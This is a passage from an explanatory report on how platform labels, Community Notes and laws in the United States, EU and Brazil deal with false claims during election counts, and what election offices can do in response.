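*Twitter flagged Donald Trump's tweets with election misinformation* (Sanderson, Brown and colleagues, 2021) examined Trump's tweets from 1 November 2020 to 8 January 2021. It compared tweets that Twitter left alone, tweets that it labelled, and the few that it stopped people from sharing or liking. Labelled tweets spread further than tweets without a label. Blocking limited a tweet's spread on Twitter, but the blocked messages appeared more often on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit than the others, and reached more people there.

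Twitter labelled Trump's most inflammatory claims, which would probably have spread furthest anyway, so that last finding does not show that labels backfire. *The Impact of Twitter Labels on Misinformation Spread and User Engagement* (Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman, 2022) found that adding a label did not, overall, change how much people shared Trump's tweets, but that labels whose wording closely matched the claim reduced engagement. A label such as "Officials are still counting 300,000 postal ballots" may therefore work better than a general notice that a claim is disputed.

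Laboratory results are more favourable. In 21 experiments with more than 14,000 Americans, Martel and Rand (2024) found that fact-checkers' warnings reduced belief in false headlines by about 28 percent and willingness to share them by about 25 percent. The warnings also helped, though less, among people who distrusted fact-checkers. Participants saw the headline and the warning together, whereas a real label may arrive after a post has spread. The experiments also did not test warnings on the president's statements to his followers.

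Twitter was fairly quick to label tweets in 2020. It said it labelled about 300,000 in the two weeks around the election, and that 74 percent of the people who saw those tweets saw them with the label. User-written notes are usually slower, because a note appears only after contributors who normally disagree have rated it helpful.

How much a Community Note reduces sharing depends largely on when it appears. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that reposts on X fell by about 46 percent, on average, after a note appeared. At that rate, a note would prevent about 9 percent of a post's total sharing if it appeared after 80 percent of that sharing had happened, and about 37 percent if it appeared after 20 percent.

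NewsGuard found that 93.1 percent of the posts it identified on X advancing false claims about the midterms had no Community Note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Only 13 posts had one, which implies a sample of about 190. Musk, who has 241.5 million followers, had posted at least four of the claims, all without notes. NewsGuard chose which claims to look for, so 93.1 percent is not a rate for all falsehoods on X. The study also ended before the votes were counted.

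Notes work best on subjects with broad agreement, and a disputed count has little. A claim of victory should be easier to address than most, since contributors of either party can check whether the AP has called the race. An allegation that officials "found" ballots overnight is harder, because the contributors who have to agree on the note disagree about whether there was fraud. Political Wire's *The Election Lies Are Already Starting On X* (2026) quotes the journalist Will Oremus, who called X the main place where Trump's supporters hunt for examples of voter fraud. Trump had also offered a million-dollar reward for tips that led to a conviction, giving them another reason to post.

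### Laws in the United States, Europe and Brazil

More than half of US states have passed laws on political deepfakes. Most are about candidates, and many apply only in a set period before the vote. California went further in 2024 with laws including AB 2839, which banned knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about candidates, election officials, voting machines, ballots and polling places. For officials and equipment, the ban lasted until 60 days after the election, which covers the count.

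A federal judge blocked most of that law within weeks and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. The same month he struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such material. He ruled that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The state rules best suited to a disputed count therefore never applied in full on a national election night. Minnesota's law survived an early challenge in January 2025, when a judge declined to suspend it. It covers fakes of real people but would not cover an invented poll worker or an altered results page.

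OpenAI supports a federal bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, but the bill concerns deceptive AI content about federal candidates. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the existing federal law on automated calls covers AI-made voices. That law regulates how calls are made, whatever the voice says, so it would apply to an unsolicited robocall in which a clone of a county clerk's voice announced a false result.

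The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines on how to do this identify both making and spreading generative AI content as risks, according to Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*. The guidelines advise companies to keep their election measures in place for at least a month after the vote. A company may choose other measures if it can show that they work as well.

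This law can apply to a lawful but false claim of victory, with or without AI, because it regulates how a company manages a risk. It does not require the company to remove any particular post, and the Commission's investigations take far longer than a count. It also fits chatbots badly because, as Stanusch and colleagues point out, it was designed for material that users provide, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers. Microsoft's Copilot is covered because it is part of the search engine Bing. Stanusch and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act does not deal with false information of this kind.

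Brazil has the most direct rules. In October 2022, between the two rounds of the presidential election, its electoral court, the TSE, banned spreading seriously false or misleading claims about voting, counting and totalling. Platforms normally had two hours to obey a removal order before facing fines of 100,000 to 150,000 reais an hour, but only one hour from two days before the vote until three days after it. In 2024 the court banned deepfakes in campaigns and required labels on other AI content. For 2026 it also banned new AI content that alters the image or voice of a candidate or public figure, from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it.

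| Rule | Deepfake of a candidate | False written claim about the result | After polls close |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2839 (struck down) | Yes | No | 60 days, for fakes of officials and equipment |
| EU election guidelines | Yes, as a risk to manage | Yes, as a risk to manage | At least a month |
| Brazil's 2022 resolution | If it makes a false claim about the election process | Yes | Yes, with the shortest deadline for three days |
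| Brazil's 2026 ban | Yes | No | 24 hours |

The 24-hour limit suits Brazil, where the court usually announces the winner the same evening. In a close American race it would expire while officials were still counting.

The objection to Brazil's approach is that the same court runs the election and decides which criticisms of it are false. If officials published a wrong total, as Antrim County did, a one-hour deadline would push platforms to delete accurate posts about the error before anyone had checked them. In the United States, the First Amendment would almost certainly rule out such a law. The British and Indian laws on exit polls stop applying when voting closes or soon after, which is when claims about the count begin.

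These rules leave much uncovered, including a post that Trump shared days after the midterms. Mollman (2026) reported in *Trump Shares Posts Questioning Midterm Election Results* that the post contained a chart of the national House vote and the comment that "Democrats materialized 20 million new votes". The chart compared 51.3 million Democratic votes in 2022 with 70.4 million in 2026, a rise of 19.1 million. It labeled the 2026 figure as a projection, made when officials had counted 85 percent of the expected vote. The post did not imitate anyone, so a deepfake law would not apply, and no AI company's rule covers a chart made without its tools. Trump shared the post on Truth Social, his own platform.

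### What election offices do

Election offices can publish the facts that a false post leaves out, though they cannot remove the post. The most useful fact during a count is the number of ballots still uncounted. A 2021 Georgia law requires counties to publish the number of ballots cast, by type, by 10 p.m. on election night. Pennsylvania counties that accept certain state grants must publish the number of postal ballots they have received by just after midnight. In the worked example, such a notice would show that 300,000 postal ballots remained while A led by 56,000. Decision desks and chatbots could use the same figure.

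Offices can also prepare explanations before election day, such as the Arizona video described earlier. Several states, including North Carolina and Kentucky, have published pages that answer common rumours. These pages work better for claims that return at every election, such as "ballots appeared overnight", than for new rumours.

Since 2021 the federal government has given election offices free .gov web addresses. If a county still uses another ending, voters and chatbots lack a simple sign that its results page is official.

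Federal help with this work has shrunk since early 2025. CISA suspended the staff who worked on election misinformation, and its page correcting election rumours went offline. The government stopped funding the centre through which election offices shared warnings about cyberattacks, and the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence. Before these cuts, federal agencies traced the fake Bucks County video to Russia within a day, which a county could not have done by itself.

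Companies have filled part of the gap. OpenAI has offered state election authorities and makers of voting systems free access to models that find security weaknesses. Google offers free protection against attacks that take websites offline, which could have helped Knox County in 2018. CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms* reports that David Becker of the Center for Election Innovation and Research welcomed OpenAI's plan and hoped other platforms would follow. These offers protect election systems and websites, but they don't give county clerks someone to call on election night who can trace a fake recording.
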